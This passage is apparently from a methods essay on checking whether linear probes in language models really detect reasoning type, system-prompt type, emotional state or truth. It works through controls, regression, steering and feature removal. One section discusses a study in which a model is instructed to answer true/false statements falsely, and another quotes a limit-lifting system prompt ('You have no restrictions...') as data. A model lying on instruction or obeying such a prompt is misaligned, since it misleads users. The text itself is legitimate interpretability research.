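Scoring higher than the meaningless directions doesn't rule out a confound either. If all the positive prompts were politer than the negative ones, the original direction would contain politeness, but the random signs would mostly cancel it in the meaningless directions. The original could then score higher because of politeness alone.

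### Subtracting the wording

Another approach is to estimate what wording contributes to the activations and subtract it. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* tried this on Qwen3-14B with 250 problems from each of three benchmarks. LogiQA represented deduction, ARC represented generalisation from examples, and αNLI represented inference to the best explanation.

The researchers recorded each problem's benchmark, its number of answer options and the length of the model's response. They fitted a regression that predicts the activations from these three features, subtracted the predictions, and trained new probes on what remained. Accuracy fell from 100% to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. This drop is their main reason for attributing the separation to format.

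But the regression would have produced this result no matter what the activations represented. The table shows why, using three made-up activations per benchmark, each a single number.

| Benchmark | Activations | Average | After subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA | 9, 10, 11 | 10 | −1, 0, 1 |
| ARC | 4, 5, 6 | 5 | −1, 0, 1 |
| αNLI | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | −1, 0, 1 |

If a regression knows which benchmark a problem came from, its best prediction is that benchmark's average activation. Subtracting it leaves every benchmark with an average of zero. When all the classes have the same average, the logistic regression that fits best has weights of zero, so the probe can only guess. Including the number of options and the response length doesn't change this, because the remainders still average zero within each benchmark. (The researchers used ridge regression, which shrinks the predictions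 slightly and so leaves a trace of the original differences.)

Every deduction problem came from LogiQA, so subtracting the LogiQA average also removes whatever the model represents about deduction. The result would have been the same if the activations had contained only the type of reasoning.

Suppose an activation equals 3 × content + 2 × format, where each is +1 or −1. If content and format are always equal, regressing the activations on format gives a coefficient of 5 and a residual of zero. If the prompts include every combination equally often, as in a crossed grid, the coefficient is 2 and the residual is 3 × content. Regression can therefore recover content only if format varies while content stays the same.

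The researchers acknowledge that including the benchmark's name may remove real signal, and they suggest a milder version that uses only the number of options and the response length. That version would still remove too much, because αNLI problems have two options and problems from the other two benchmarks have four. The regression would therefore erase the average difference between αNLI and the other two combined, whatever caused it.

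The paper is right that perfect accuracy in this design is no evidence of distinct reasoning types, but it doesn't establish that format is the explanation. The probe remained nearly perfect when only LogiQA and ARC were used, which both have four options. Vocabulary, subject matter or reasoning could explain that result. The paper also reports that a classifier given only the number of options scored 33.3%. This is puzzling, because the number of options identifies αNLI exactly, and guessing between LogiQA and ARC would bring the total to about 67%.

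### Recognising the prompt

To check whether wording affects the activations, a researcher can also train a probe to predict the type of prompt. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) did this with five types of system prompt: minimal instructions, personas, safety rules, output formats and areas of expertise. They combined 19 prompts with 100 user queries to make 1,900 examples. For each example, they subtracted the activation without a system prompt from the activation with one, then trained a probe at every layer to identify the prompt type from the difference.

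Across 14 models, average accuracy was 97.8%, compared with 21% for guessing. By a separate similarity measure, safety prompts noticeably changed activations in only 7.3% of layers, while personas did so in 50.3%. Usama and Chang conclude that models encode the type of prompt at every layer, but that safety instructions hardly change the computation.

The 97.8% doesn't establish that models encode the type. Usama and Chang describe ordinary five-fold cross-validation, which trains a probe on four fifths of the examples and tests it on the rest. They don't mention keeping all the examples of one prompt in the same fold. If they didn't, the same 19 prompts appear in both training and test, and only the combinations with user queries are new.

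A probe could then identify each prompt and memorise its type. This would be easy if each prompt shifted the activations in its own consistent way. A linear classifier can divide 19 points into any groups if the points have at least 18 dimensions and are not unusually aligned, and activations in these models have more than a thousand dimensions.

The categories give another reason for doubt, because one of the four safety prompts is "You have no restrictions. Answer any question freely." A probe that groups this prompt with instructions to refuse harmful requests may have memorised it or may be responding to the topic of restrictions, but it can't be detecting a request for caution.

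A control task would fit this problem well if it used whole prompts in place of words. The researcher would randomly assign the 19 prompts to five groups and train a probe to predict the group. If accuracy stayed near 98%, the original result would show only that activations differ from prompt to prompt. Testing on entire prompts left out of training would be more direct, but the estimate would be rough with three or four prompts per type.

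### Positive and negative controls

These checks all test whether a high score is misleading. A positive control instead tests whether the probe responds when the concept is known to be present. This matters most when a study finds no effect, because a broken probe would produce the same result.

*Don't Ask* trained probes for happiness, interest, focus and impulsiveness in eight models, then compared the probes' scores with the models' own ratings of these states. Scores taken before a model received the rating question were barely related to its ratings. Even in the cases with a significant positive relationship, the probe explained only 2.0% of the variance in the ratings on average. One possible explanation was that the probes, which were built from single replies, didn't work in long conversations.

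To test this, the researchers scored replies from conversations that each model had been told to rewrite to express the high or low end of a state. Replies meant to express the high end scored higher in all 32 combinations of model and state, and the difference was significant in every case except interest in Qwen2.5-7B. This rules out dead or reversed probes as a general explanation.

The control doesn't identify what the probes respond to. Its replies and the training replies both came from instructions to express one end or the other, so a probe could pass by detecting a stylistic habit that these instructions produce. For example, a probe that counted exclamation marks might pass as a happiness probe. The researchers accept that their probes may measure the emotion a reply expresses, not a state that exists independently of it.

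A negative control changes something that should not affect the probe's score. The researchers tested probes that had passed the positive control, comparing the activation at the start of the reply to a rating question with that at the start of the reply to the user's real next message. Asking about the model's emotional state moved the probe's score up or down by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the previous reply moved it by the same amount, even though it didn't mention emotion. Both questions require a number from 0 to 9 and have almost identical wording, so much of the movement probably comes from the form of the request.

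### Steering and random directions

Researchers can also check whether a probe's direction affects behaviour by adding it to the activations while the model writes, as Kwon did. This is called steering. *Don't Ask* steered in opposite directions and had another model judge which of the two replies better expressed the intended state. The judge chose correctly in 63% to 97% of cases, depending on the model and state. Steering also changed the models' ratings in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations.

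A large enough push in any direction can disturb a model, so the researchers also steered the two smallest Llama models along 20 random directions of the same length. Only four of the eight probe directions changed the ratings more than every random direction did. The effect of the other four could have come from the size of the push rather than its direction.

A failure to beat random directions is also weak evidence when the test is small. The researchers behind *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* steered the model on at most 15 problems that it had previously got wrong. It then solved 40.0% of them, compared with an average of 31.7% under 20 random directions. Five of the random directions did at least as well as the chosen one, so

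p = (5 + 1) / (20 + 1) = 0.286

With 15 problems, a single extra success changes the result by almost seven points. The experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

The design of some interventions partly determines their result. Usama and Chang took activations produced with a system prompt and replaced them with activations produced without one. The output changed more when they did this at the five layers the prompt had affected most than at the five it had affected least. They treat this as causal evidence, but swapping two similar activations is unlikely to change much in any model.

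### Removing the parts of a direction

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, asked whether the features that contribute most to a probe are the ones that the model uses. They applied the general truth direction described by Bürger and colleagues to Gemma-2-9B while instructing the model to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly. The direction still separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

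In one study, researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The dictionary in this study had 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how closely each one aligns with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" is to each one. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. They then subtracted groups of features from the activations and counted how many answers changed.

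| What they removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| The whole truth direction | 18.1% |
| Features high in both rankings | 13% with 16 features, 27% with 54 |
| Features high only in the probe's ranking | 6% |
| Random features | 1% |

The features that mattered only to the probe changed its score more than the shared ones did, but changed fewer of the model's answers. A feature can therefore have a large weight in a probe but little effect on the model's behaviour. The gap narrowed when Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, where the shared features changed 12.2% of answers and the probe-only features changed 8.5%. The evidence is also limited to one layer of one model.

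Removing the whole direction changed far more answers than removing random features, so the direction does affect the model's answers. It is less clear that the effect comes from truth. In a test on 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 the other way. But the model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the 800, so far more answers could change from "True" to "False" than the reverse.

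Accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%, or by about 58 statements, so roughly 74 of the 90 changed answers went from correct to wrong. This fits the idea that the features represent truth and had been pushing the model towards honest answers, but they could also encode a general tendency to say "True". Under instructions to lie, the model may have been least certain about the true statements it still called true, and a small push towards "False" would change those answers first. Tiwari and colleagues claim only that the features control the output, and they caution that this doesn't identify a mechanism for deception.

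The same ambiguity applies to wording. Suppose a researcher steers a model with the direction found by contrasting polite moral questions with blunt non-moral commands. The model's replies become gentler, and a judge says that they show more moral concern. Random directions of the same length have no such effect, so the direction does change behaviour. But politeness could be responsible for the whole change, because the intervention acts on everything in the direction, including any wording that the training prompts put there.

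### Matching checks to errors

| Check | Error it catches | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Control task | The probe memorises words or whole prompts | Wording varies with the label |
| Shuffled labels | Chance could produce the score | Wording varies with the label |
| Surface baseline | Words or length are enough to solve the test set | Grammar or tone gives away the label |
| Meaningless direction | Any direction would score about as well | The two sides of the contrast differ in wording |
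| Regression on wording | Wording contributes to the score, if it also varies within each class | Subtracting the wording removes the content too |
| Positive control | The probe doesn't respond to its concept | The probe responds to the style that goes with the concept |
| Negative control | An irrelevant change moves the score | Other irrelevant changes move it |
| Steering against random directions | Any push of the same size would have the same effect | Wording in the direction causes the effect |
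| Removing features | The model makes little use of what the probe reads | The features affect the answer for another reason |
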